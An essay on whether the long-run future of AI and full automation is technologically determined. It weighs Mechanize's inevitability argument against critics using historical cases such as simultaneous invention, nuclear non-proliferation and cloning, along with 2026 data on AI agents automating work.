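# Is the Long-Run Future of AI Already Determined? Technofeudalism and the Alternatives

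## What does it mean to call the future of AI open or determined?

Several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. AGI combined with capable robots could bring about full automation, in which machines do virtually all economically valuable work without human labour. Writers disagree about whether life in such a world would be good, and about whether anything people do now will affect how good it is. The second dispute is hard to follow because the words used in it, such as "inevitable", "determined" and "open", have several meanings.

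Here, a feature of the future is determined if it would turn out roughly the same whatever people now choose, and open if present choices or chance could still make it turn out very differently. If a ball rolls over ground that slopes down into a single valley, it ends up in roughly the same place wherever it starts and whoever kicks it. If the ground has several valleys separated by ridges, a light kick near a ridge can determine which valley the ball ends up in.

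### Four questions

People who say that AI's future is already settled may have any of four questions in mind:

1. What gets built? Does somebody eventually make AGI, and which other technologies come with it?
2. Who or what does the work? Do people still have jobs once machines could do them?
3. Who owns and governs? Do many people control the machines and the state, or a few, or no human at all?
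4. Which values finally prevail? What does the resulting civilisation care about and spend its wealth on?

The future of AI can be determined in some respects and open in others. Someone can think that AGI arrives in every plausible history and still have no idea which values will prevail a century later. The end of the British Empire is a small-scale example. Keller argues in *Water Above the Ocean* that America, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent sooner or later because the empire cost too much to run. Yet the United States still protects freedom of speech more strongly than comparable countries, which Keller attributes to Americans making it a priority in the 1780s. If Keller is right, British rule was bound to end, but the values of the former colonies could have turned out differently.

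The opposite combination is also coherent. Someone might think that the choice of technologies is wide open but still expect competition to push every surviving society towards the same values.

A fixed answer to one question about AI's future never settles the next without extra premises. Machines that can do all work will actually do it all only if employers prefer them, customers accept them and governments allow it. The further conclusion that a few people will own everything depends on claims about property, tax and political power. Those claims may be true, but people who call the outcome "inevitable" often assume them without argument.

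### Fixed, foreseen, fated

Philosophers use "determinism" in a stricter sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Nobody has settled whether our world is like that, but the debate about AI can go on without an answer.

Inevitability concerns a whole family of possible histories, as Bouterse (2016) explains in *Nature and history*, which discusses whether science could have developed differently. Two deterministic worlds might differ very slightly in 1914, so that an assassin kills the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand in the first but not in the second. The First World War was inevitable if it happens in both worlds and contingent if it happens only in the first, even though physical law fixes every event in both. Inevitability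 therefore depends on whether similar histories converge or diverge. In the same way, the laws of motion fix the path of a ball exactly on ground with one valley and on ground with seven, but only on the ground with seven could a kick have sent the ball into a different valley.

*Historical contingency* (1997), a paper in the philosophy of history, proposes that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, which makes contingency a matter of degree. One merit of the proposal is that it sets aside the question of free will while keeping the idea that human action makes a difference.

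An outcome can be fixed even if nobody can work it out beforehand, so an unpredictable future isn't necessarily open. If there is only one valley, a ball rolling downhill will reach the valley floor even when fog hides it from everyone. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and so found nothing uncertain. Later mathematicians showed that no reasoner inside the world could do that calculation, and the study of chaos showed that even a small system that obeys exact laws can be unpredictable.

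Expert disagreement about AI doesn't show that the future is still up to us. It may only reflect how uncertain the experts are. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the disagreement to differing views about the history of technological change, the right time frame for predictions and the possibility of non-biological intelligence, more than to facts about the machines. Even if the direction of AI is clear, it may still be possible to change it. A doctor can be confident that a patient will die without treatment, even when treatment could save them.

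That inference is close to fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Uzquiano's *Fatalism* sets out a well-known argument for it, the Idle Argument. Suppose you are ill, and it is already true either that you will recover or that you will not. If you will recover, you will do so whether or not you consult a doctor. If you will not, consulting one won't help. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

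The problem is the phrase "whether or not". It may be true that you will recover because you are going to call the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism makes a similar point about a man who shaved one morning. The statement that he would shave was true, but he could have chosen not to, and then it would have been false.

Most serious arguments that AI's future is determined rest on incentives, which work through choices, so they are not fatalist in this sense. The claim is that enough people, facing the same rewards, would choose the same way in nearly every history. We can check this by asking how uniform the rewards are and whether anyone could alter them. Fisher and Severini note that believing in a transformative AGI creates competitive pressure to get there first, so the belief in inevitability might itself alter the rewards.

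### Destination, date and route

Even if there is only one valley, when and how the ball reaches the bottom are still open. A log across the slope can hold it up for years, and it may come down the gentle side or over a cliff.

American politicians and executives have tended to treat AI this way. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, OpenAI head Sam Altman testified as if the technology's existence were a given and people could choose only when and how to release it. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that because AI was inevitable, attempts to pause its development were unfeasible. But the choice of when and how to release AI can matter a great deal. A thirty-year delay would last most of a working life, and the timing could matter more than anything else to someone whose disease an earlier AI might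 have cured.

Whether two routes lead to the same place can depend on how finely the destination is described. Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully. India's independence came with millions displaced and hundreds of thousands dead, and Keller points out that the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. All three countries ended up "no longer under British rule", but a more detailed description would show different outcomes. Much of the argument over determinism depends on this choice of description. Bouterse makes a similar observation about science, where the dispute depends on what counts as a "significantly different" outcome. The claim that all routes lead to full automation could be true and still leave out most of what people want to know.

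Social scientists call a process path-dependent when its later state depends on which of several possible earlier events happened. The economic historian David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, uses the term for processes that are contingent and irreversible. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) summarises the sociologist James Mahoney's account, in which such a process is highly sensitive to early events, those events cannot be explained from the starting conditions, and what follows them is fairly deterministic.

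Mahoney's last condition means that one history can be open in one decade and determined in the next, so any claim that the future is open needs a date. Bouterse, writing in 2015, gives the example of science in 2065. On the view that science is contingent, the content of science in 2065 was much more fixed by 2015 than it had been in 1915, because scientists had passed so many branching points by then. A lock-in is an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely than before.

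### Heilbroner's question

The dispute is much older than AI. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives us a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill gives us one with industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) took this remark as a statement of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a fixed course and largely determines the form of society. He examined how much of that view was correct.

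Heilbroner thought technology roughly follows a fixed course. He observed that inventors working apart often make the same discovery at about the same time, that great leaps are rare (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can often say in general terms what will be possible in a few decades. He attributed these patterns to two constraints, the stock of knowledge and the practical skill of an age. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. An engine that could power a factory needed large iron cylinders cast to a close fit, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled with that even in the eighteenth century.

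Heilbroner admitted that he knew of no empirical studies on the point, and that it is easy to see a sequence as necessary after the fact. The second admission is more damaging, because the record shows only what inventors found, not what they could have found. The economist Clancy argues that the range of possible technologies is probably very large, since new ones combine old ones, and that inventors have explored it haphazardly, though he also thinks early accidents can steer technology's overall course only so far. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that someone soon picks up an idea once it is ripe, but weaker evidence for what Heilbroner called "one and only one grand avenue of advance".

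Heilbroner was more guarded about the form of society. A steam-driven factory needs workers who turn up at set hours and managers who supervise them, so the technology shapes how work is organised, but it does not determine who owns the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist while running much the same machines as the capitalist countries, and Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives us the industrial manager. He wrote that we cannot say whether the coming age of computers will bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", only that it will bring the technician and the bureaucrat. In terms of the four questions, he thought that what gets built is largely fixed, that it strongly shapes how work is organised, and that ownership is open. Full automation would replace the technician and the bureaucrat too, so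 even the part of his forecast he thought certain would hold only until then.

Heilbroner also saw influence running from society to machines. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but caught on in neither country. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them and labour was expensive. Slave labour seems generally to have discouraged the use of machinery. For these reasons he called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James.

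He ended by arguing that determinism is itself a product of history. Machines seem to drive events in a period when markets spread every innovation automatically and the public bodies that might guide technology are still rudimentary. On this view, people can change the course of technology by building institutions. He also thought society's surrender to market forces was declining, but about a decade later governments in Britain and the United States began a long period of deregulation.

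### How the future came to look contingent

Heilbroner remarked in another work that the rulers of the earliest civilisations recorded their hopes of triumph and fears of ruin, but left no sign that they expected the material conditions of life to change. Moynihan (2026) quotes this remark in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* and sets out to explain it. For Aristotle, the possible was whatever sometimes happens. Given an endless past, everything possible had therefore already happened and would happen again. Plato's ideal republic was in this sense a return to something that had existed before. As late as 1715, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reasoned that a book of 100 million letters could hold a year's public history of the earth, that the number of such books is finite, and that history must therefore eventually repeat itself.

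Moynihan describes how thinkers slowly abandoned this picture. Around 1300 the theologian John Duns Scotus redefined the contingent as something whose opposite could have been actual at the same moment, which allowed for possibilities that never come true. Geologists then found that the earth had a beginning and that extinct species do not return. Darwin explained that they cannot return because each species depends on an unbroken line of ancestors. Twentieth-century cosmologists concluded that the universe also had a beginning, and from the 1980s evidence that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs made the rise of mammals look like luck. Moynihan calls the result Deep Possibility, the recognition that far more is possible than will ever happen.

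The most useful idea here for the AI debate is ergodicity, which comes from physics. A system is ergodic if, given enough time, it visits all its possible states over and over. A non-ergodic system can enter states that it never leaves, as when a species goes extinct. If the ground under the ball keeps shaking hard enough to throw it over every ridge, the ball will wander through all the valleys forever, and the effect of any kick today will eventually disappear. For present choices to matter in the long run, there must be several valleys, and at least one must be deep enough to hold the ball.

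Moynihan's history offers only limited evidence about AI. It concerns species, planets and stars, and it covers mostly the Western scientific tradition. An asteroid strike shows that evolution could have produced a world without people, but not that industrial societies, once they exist, could settle into lastingly different orders. The history is still a reason for caution, because thinkers in one century after another underestimated how much was possible.

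### The camps today

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), founders of the company Mechanize, are the clearest determinists. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that full automation will come whatever people decide, and they welcome it. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, also expects a highly automated future but thinks the route there and the kind of government in charge still matter. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

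In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues for differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers. The AI researcher Kulveit thinks humanity could become coordinated enough to choose its own path through the possible technologies (*Jan Kulveit's Shortform*). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) draws on the history and sociology of technology to argue that the future probably contains more forks than determinist accounts of AI allow.

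Other writers focus more on who owns the machines than on who does the work. The economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that capitalism is already giving way to technofeudalism, an economy ruled by rents paid to the owners of digital platforms. Others use the word for a fixed hierarchy that would form after AI made labour worthless. Some people doubt that AGI would transform society at all.

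## Must AI that replaces all human work be built?

Barnett and colleagues think so. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the barriers only delay the water. Their argument has five steps:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones. Together they form a "tech tree" that nobody designed and that limits what people can build at any moment.
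2. Inventors who know nothing of each other often make the same invention at about the same time, so inventions follow soon after they become possible.
3. Societies that had no contact developed similar technologies and institutions, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. Humanity cannot forgo a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
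5. AI that does whole jobs by itself will have that kind of advantage over AI that helps people do their jobs.

They conclude that full automation will come, and that people can choose only between hastening it and waiting for somebody else to start it.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument. The company aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Engineers who believe the conclusion have less reason to turn the job down. That is a good reason to check the argument's steps, but it doesn't make any of them false. Drago, the most detailed critic, also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, a company building AI models that work for individual users.

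Barnett and colleagues predict that, whatever people choose, they will end up with much the same inventions, "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". This prediction covers whether technologies arrive, their order, and the form they take, but not their date of arrival, which the founders of Mechanize hope to bring forward. Good evidence that a technology will arrive can be poor evidence about its place in the order or the form it will take.

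### Simultaneous invention

Barnett and colleagues cite three cases of near-simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the method that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran a jet engine in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle did in Britain. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues also cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought such "multiples" were the normal pattern in science and that one-off discoveries were what needed explaining. More recently, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 in 2022, and they infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to do so became available only around 2020.

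Kelly (2010) collects much more evidence of this kind in the chapter *Convergence* of *What Technology Wants*. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American academic scientists, and 46 per cent believed that somebody had beaten them to a result once or twice. The psychologist Dean Simonton assembled 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and found that the number of discoverers per case followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small chance of making the same discovery. Kelly takes this to mean that discoverers are nearly interchangeable.

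By the same mathematics, if a ripe idea attracts *m* discoverers on average, the Poisson formula gives a chance of e^(−*m*) that nobody finds it. That is about 37 per cent when *m* is one and about 5 per cent when *m* is three. But later generations can still find an idea that one generation misses. If each generation searches afresh and *m* is one each time, the chance that the idea remains undiscovered after three generations is e^(−3), again about 5 per cent. So in this simple model, discovery is very likely eventually but can be delayed by decades.

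Sometimes an invention comes much later than it could have. Fortier-Dubois, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, has charted more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 connections between them, and finds that inventions always descend from something earlier, which supports the idea of a tech tree. Yet Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, while the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, when Europeans already had mechanical clocks.

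The timing of advanced AI may have depended just as much on people's choices. Drago points out that Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy might have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Drago concludes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. The evidence for "decades" is thin, because it rests on experts shortening their forecasts, and they may have done so because they had overestimated how hard the problem was. If Barnett and colleagues are right about computing power, nobody could have built GPT-4 much earlier than OpenAI did, though it could easily have come later.

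The tech tree is weaker evidence for a fixed order of invention than it looks, because it requires only that each invention come after its prerequisites. The six inventions in two unconnected chains of three, for example, can appear in 20 different orders. Drago points out that nobody needs to build bigger arrows before building bigger shields, and that defences against cyberattacks can be developed before the attacks. This flexibility weakens the claim that order is fixed and makes differential technological development possible, but it doesn't show that any particular technology will never arrive.

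The form a technology takes is even less fixed, and Kelly agrees, though he believes that the general course of technology is inevitable. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs differed in filament, wiring, voltage and base. Kelly concludes that the electric bulb was inevitable but its particular design was not. The wartime race to harness nuclear energy is a cleaner test, because secrecy kept the teams apart. Six teams independently found the same formula for when a chain reaction would sustain itself. They wrote it differently and made different assumptions, and four of them largely ignored it as mere theory. Only two teams built it into their experiments, and one of those made the bomb. If AI follows this pattern, somebody will build a machine that can do any job, but its user, its maker or nobody could end up controlling it.

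### Societies that never met

Most simultaneous inventors were not very independent. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Inventors with the same training, tools and customers tend to take the same next step, so simultaneous invention is weak evidence of what a different civilisation would have done.

For that reason Barnett and colleagues turn to the Aztecs. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had developed separately from Europeans for over 10,000 years. Both societies had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, money, monumental stone buildings, monarchs, hereditary nobles and tax bureaucracies.

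The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia with Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which they appeared in each region, on a scale where 1.00 means identical sequences. The three regions scored 0.93, and adding the Americas lowered the score to 0.85. Some of this agreement is trivial, since people need blades before they can make axes, but pottery also came before metalwork everywhere, for no obvious reason. The larger problem is that the list contains only innovations that at least three regions made, so it leaves out everything that only one society thought of. Only 22 of the 53 also appeared in the Americas.

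Drago's best counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the inventions that separate civilisations share. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built wide limestone roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that a wheelbarrow needs no animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. The Romans also had a very durable concrete that later builders did not know how to make for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own.

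These cases refute the idea that every society finds the one efficient solution, but not the weaker claim that societies usually converge. A determinist can also use the Aztecs to argue that a society can go without a useful technology for thousands of years if no rival has it, but not for long once a rival does. The Spaniards and their local allies took the Aztec capital within about two years of Cortés's arrival. This argument is about competition and doesn't assume that isolated peoples think alike. It is also more relevant to AI, because no country today is isolated.

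### Technologies too useful to refuse

The essay relies on competition from this point on. Early in the essay, Barnett and colleagues write that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place. Later, discussing nuclear power and human cloning, which governments have restrained, they limit this claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages.

Drago objects that they have narrowed the claim, and that the narrow version is unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology, its advantage must have been decisive, and if they don't, it can't have been. The objection is sound as far as the historical law goes. Testing the law would require measuring a technology's advantage before knowing whether people adopted it, and the essay contains no such measure. Similarly, anyone who holds that useful technologies always spread "eventually" can answer every counterexample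 by saying that not enough time has passed.

This charge applies less to the forecast about AI, because we can estimate the advantage of an AI worker beforehand by comparing its cost, speed and reliability with a person's. Someone could reject everything Barnett and colleagues say about aluminium and the Aztecs and still find their forecast convincing, provided that autonomous machines do outcompete people who use tools.

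### Tools and autonomous machines

Barnett and colleagues explain that advantage with the example of cleaning a room. A company can give a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, or it can use a humanoid robot that does the whole job. The equipment still requires a person in every room, but a company that wants to clean a thousand rooms at once can build a thousand humanoid robots and employ no cleaners.

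Simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and machines come to do nine of those hours' work instantly, while the last hour still needs the person. Output per worker can then rise at most tenfold. If the human part falls to six minutes, the ceiling is a hundredfold. In general, if a share *s* of the original working time still needs a person, the ceiling is 1/*s*. It disappears only when *s* reaches zero, and then output depends on how many machines there are.

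So companies have a constant incentive to remove the last bit of human work, unless it is worth keeping. If a human check catches expensive mistakes, a company that drops it may lose money until machines can check equally well. Demand also sets a limit, since someone with three rooms has no use for a thousand robots. And where customers want a person, as many do in childcare, a faster machine doesn't give them what they are paying for. One determined company could build AI capable of full automation, so the claim that somebody will build it is safer than the claim that it will take over virtually every job.

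Drago's alternative is AI that keeps people competitive, such as personal models trained on one user's knowledge and loyal to that user, powerful systems for narrow scientific problems, and cheap models that small firms can run on their own computers. Drago expects a huge market of people who will pay to stay employable as machines threaten more jobs. Individuals outnumber companies, so makers of such tools could get faster feedback, and their products could become cheaper with scale, as solar panels did. Researchers could also influence which kind of AI gets built, because few people can advance the frontier and they can choose what to work on.

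This is the most important of Drago's replies because, if it worked, it would defeat the conclusion itself. It is also the most speculative, as Drago admits. The market depends on people having money to spend, and Drago concedes that it would shrink if automation got far enough to cut their incomes. Both levers work best early, since human researchers become less necessary as AI takes over more research.

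Events since 2025 have also weakened one of Drago's supporting points, that tools which assist people are more useful than autonomous agents. Barnett and colleagues agreed with this at the time, when agents were still unreliable, but it is no longer a safe assumption.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

OpenAI's staff have been moving from chatbots to agents as their main way of using AI, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*. An agent carries out a task over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. By June 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was generating 56 times as much AI output as in November 2025, and even the legal department was generating 13 times as much.

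Automation has gone furthest in software. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent by 2026, with human developers reviewing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing work than writing code.

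AI is also doing a growing part of AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the research organisation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time, and agents can run for a long time without achieving much.

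According to the same announcement, however, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI aims to have a fuller automated researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic has run into a limit on human attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents its employees directed were working six hours for every human hour. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend around 80 per cent of a session waiting for a person to respond. The company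 is still hiring more technical staff, but juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*.

Ordinary companies have gained less. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted coding AI at different times, comparing adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it. With agents, the firms produced 30 per cent more lines of code but did not finish planned tasks and product features measurably faster. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* attributes this to slower review. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49 per cent, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. This is an example of the 1/*s* ceiling, because writing got faster while reviewing didn't, and reviewing came to limit the pace.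 The data end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the models released since.

Automation of physical work lags behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found in the spring that robots still struggled in unstructured environments, with driverless cars a notable exception. A stranger's untidy bedroom is highly unstructured, so Barnett and colleagues' cleaning robot is still some way off.

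The past year has mostly gone their way. Agents are displacing simpler tools where both are available, and companies have good reason to remove any human bottleneck they identify. But the figures can't show whether the remaining human share of the work will shrink to zero. People do some of that work because AI still can't do it alone, and better models should reduce that part. Other human involvement remains because companies want it. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credits AI's help in building its successors for a recent leap in the company's models, but says Google will keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control. Better models alone won't remove that oversight unless someone decides to give it up.

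### Would competition force everyone's hand?

Barnett and colleagues expect competition to force nations to adopt advanced AI. They write that any nation that chose not to would quickly fall far behind.

AI companies talk in much the same way. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making AI that improves its own successors the core of the business plan. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and on his reading it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Even inside one company, work tends to shift elsewhere when part of it is restricted. In August OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its Astra model, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power used for Astra-class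 training and experiments fell by 59 per cent, but researchers made up about 85 per cent of that drop by running other models.

All of this is evidence about acting alone. A company that slows down by itself loses ground to its rivals, but not if they all slow down too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reports. Some critics of Mechanize go further and argue that humanity's ability to act as a single agent is growing, so a better-coordinated civilisation could choose its path through the tech tree. This reply does challenge the conclusion, because step four of the argument assumes that rivals cannot make lasting agreements. Its weakness is timing, since institutions that can bind every major power have taken generations to build, if they were built at all, and OpenAI's target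 for an automated researcher is sixteen months away.

Other critics point to moments when one person changed history. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. A different officer might have started a nuclear war. The incident shows that civilisation's survival can depend on one decision, but it is poor evidence about inventions, because someone else is usually close to making the same one. Even Albert Einstein was only ten years or more ahead of the field with relativity, according to a biographer Kelly quotes. Individuals probably matter far more to when full automation happens and who is in charge at the time than to whether it happens.

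Two of Drago's remarks are effective rhetoric but don't address the determinists' argument. The first is that people who believe an outcome is inevitable shouldn't need to recruit for it, just as Marx shouldn't have needed to write a pamphlet urging revolution. But Barnett and colleagues say openly that they can hasten the outcome, which is a good reason to hire. The second is the name "technocalvinism", which suggests that determinists want to escape blame. Some of them may, but they could still be right about the future.

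Keller accepts more of the determinist case than any other critic here. Rice needs shared irrigation while wheat suits family farms, and Keller thinks differences like these explain a good deal about the societies that grew each crop. But some water stays frozen in glaciers for a million years instead of flowing to the ocean. In the same way, the Amish have kept their way of life in the middle of modern America, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. These exceptions show that a society can resist strong incentives for a long time, but not that most will. The Amish also live under the protection of a state that did industrialise.

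Keller's objection to hurrying is much stronger. Going faster gives society less time to adapt and plan, which raises every risk of the transition. Going slower also causes deaths, and Keller expects resistance to self-driving cars to kill people who would otherwise have survived. Society has to weigh these harms against each other. Barnett and colleagues do argue that full automation is desirable, citing medical cures and material abundance, but only in a few lines at the end. Since they agree that people can speed it up or delay it, its inevitability gives them no reason to prefer an earlier date.

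## Has humanity ever held back or redirected a useful technology?

If competition makes refusal impossible, history should contain few useful technologies that people turned down. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or when the technology's advantages take decades to arrive. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead, and human cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge. But when a technology has no substitute and brings a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, they expect every effort to forgo it to fail, although governments may delay it or regulate its use.

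Testing this rule depends on what counts as failure. Kelly's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, on The Technium, separates two senses of "inevitable". In the weak sense, an invention only has to exist once, and almost anything buildable qualifies because some tinkerer will eventually build it. In the strong sense, it has to come into general use. AT&T put video telephones into New York booths after the 1964 World's Fair, attracted about 500 paying subscribers at its peak and gave up ten years later. Forty-five years after the fair, Kelly noted that video calls were free but still uncommon. About a decade after that, they were routine. So a policy can fail to stop an invention and still change when it arrives, how many people have it or what form it takes.

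### Controls that leaked

Besides nuclear weapons, Barnett and colleagues cite three failed attempts to control a technology. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers, but Protestantism spread anyway. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and industries grew up elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, pursued developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for the authorities. The effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

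These cases show how hard it is to contain something that people can copy cheaply. Once a pamphlet, design or program has crossed the border, the government that wrote the ban has no power over it. But none of these governments was trying to do without the technology. Catholic kings wanted obedient printers, Britain wanted to keep its machines to itself, and American agencies relied on strong encryption. They failed to keep a useful technology from other people, which is a different task from getting rivals to agree that none of them will have it.

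### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else comes close in destructive power and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, recounts the early history in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, and it fits their view. In 1949 an American intelligence report put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had already failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws the lesson that rivals are unlikely to see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

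Most forecasters expected nuclear weapons to keep spreading. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had so far resisted the temptation. In *The President's News Conference*, US president John F. Kennedy (1963) feared that the world, which then had four nuclear powers, might have ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. A secret study a month earlier had named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel did, India tested a device in 1974, South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989, and the other four never built any.

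In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance and law, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. States abandoned most of them. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute.

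Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the costs and benefits of the bomb and decided against it, and that policy changed both the costs and the benefits. The United States promised to defend allies that did not build one, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. After India's test, exporters of nuclear equipment coordinated their export controls. Sanctions and air strikes, such as Israel's on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, made cheating more dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first, but almost every country eventually joined, and Robichaud thinks the norm it expressed may have mattered most.

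Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that all this confirms their rule, because American protection is a substitute for a bomb. But governments created this substitute on purpose, to stop the weapons spreading. If policy can supply a substitute where none existed, the rule limits human choice much less than it first appears to. However, the protection depends on some country having the bomb, so it can explain why Germany went without one but not how the whole world could.

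Restraint also limited the number of nuclear-armed states more than the size of their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union had some 57,000 warheads aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. In January 2026 the world total was 12,187. The number of nuclear-armed states could still grow. SIPRI reports that the treaty's last three review conferences closed without an agreed final document, and that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

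### Germs, clones and reactors

The record on biological weapons is less clear. A 1972 treaty bans them, but Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* describes its enforcement mechanisms as limited, and the Soviet Union secretly continued developing them. Maas includes several biological programmes among those that states slowed or that never became very effective. The ban probably reduced the number of programmes and led others to continue in secret. Secrecy makes this effect hard to measure, and states with nuclear weapons had less need of biological ones regardless of the ban.

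Cloning is a clearer test, because people who thought human cloning was inevitable said so in print. Scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and President Bill Clinton then suspended federal funding for research on cloning people. The media scholar Dave Karpf found that writers in *WIRED* magazine insisted from 1997 to 2002 that such measures would make no difference. Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced plans to clone a human, wrote in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." *WIRED*'s February 2001 cover promised a human clone within twelve months. Michael Bishop, president of the cloning company Infigen, believed that somebody had already done it and called the work "too bloody easy", but there is still no known human clone.

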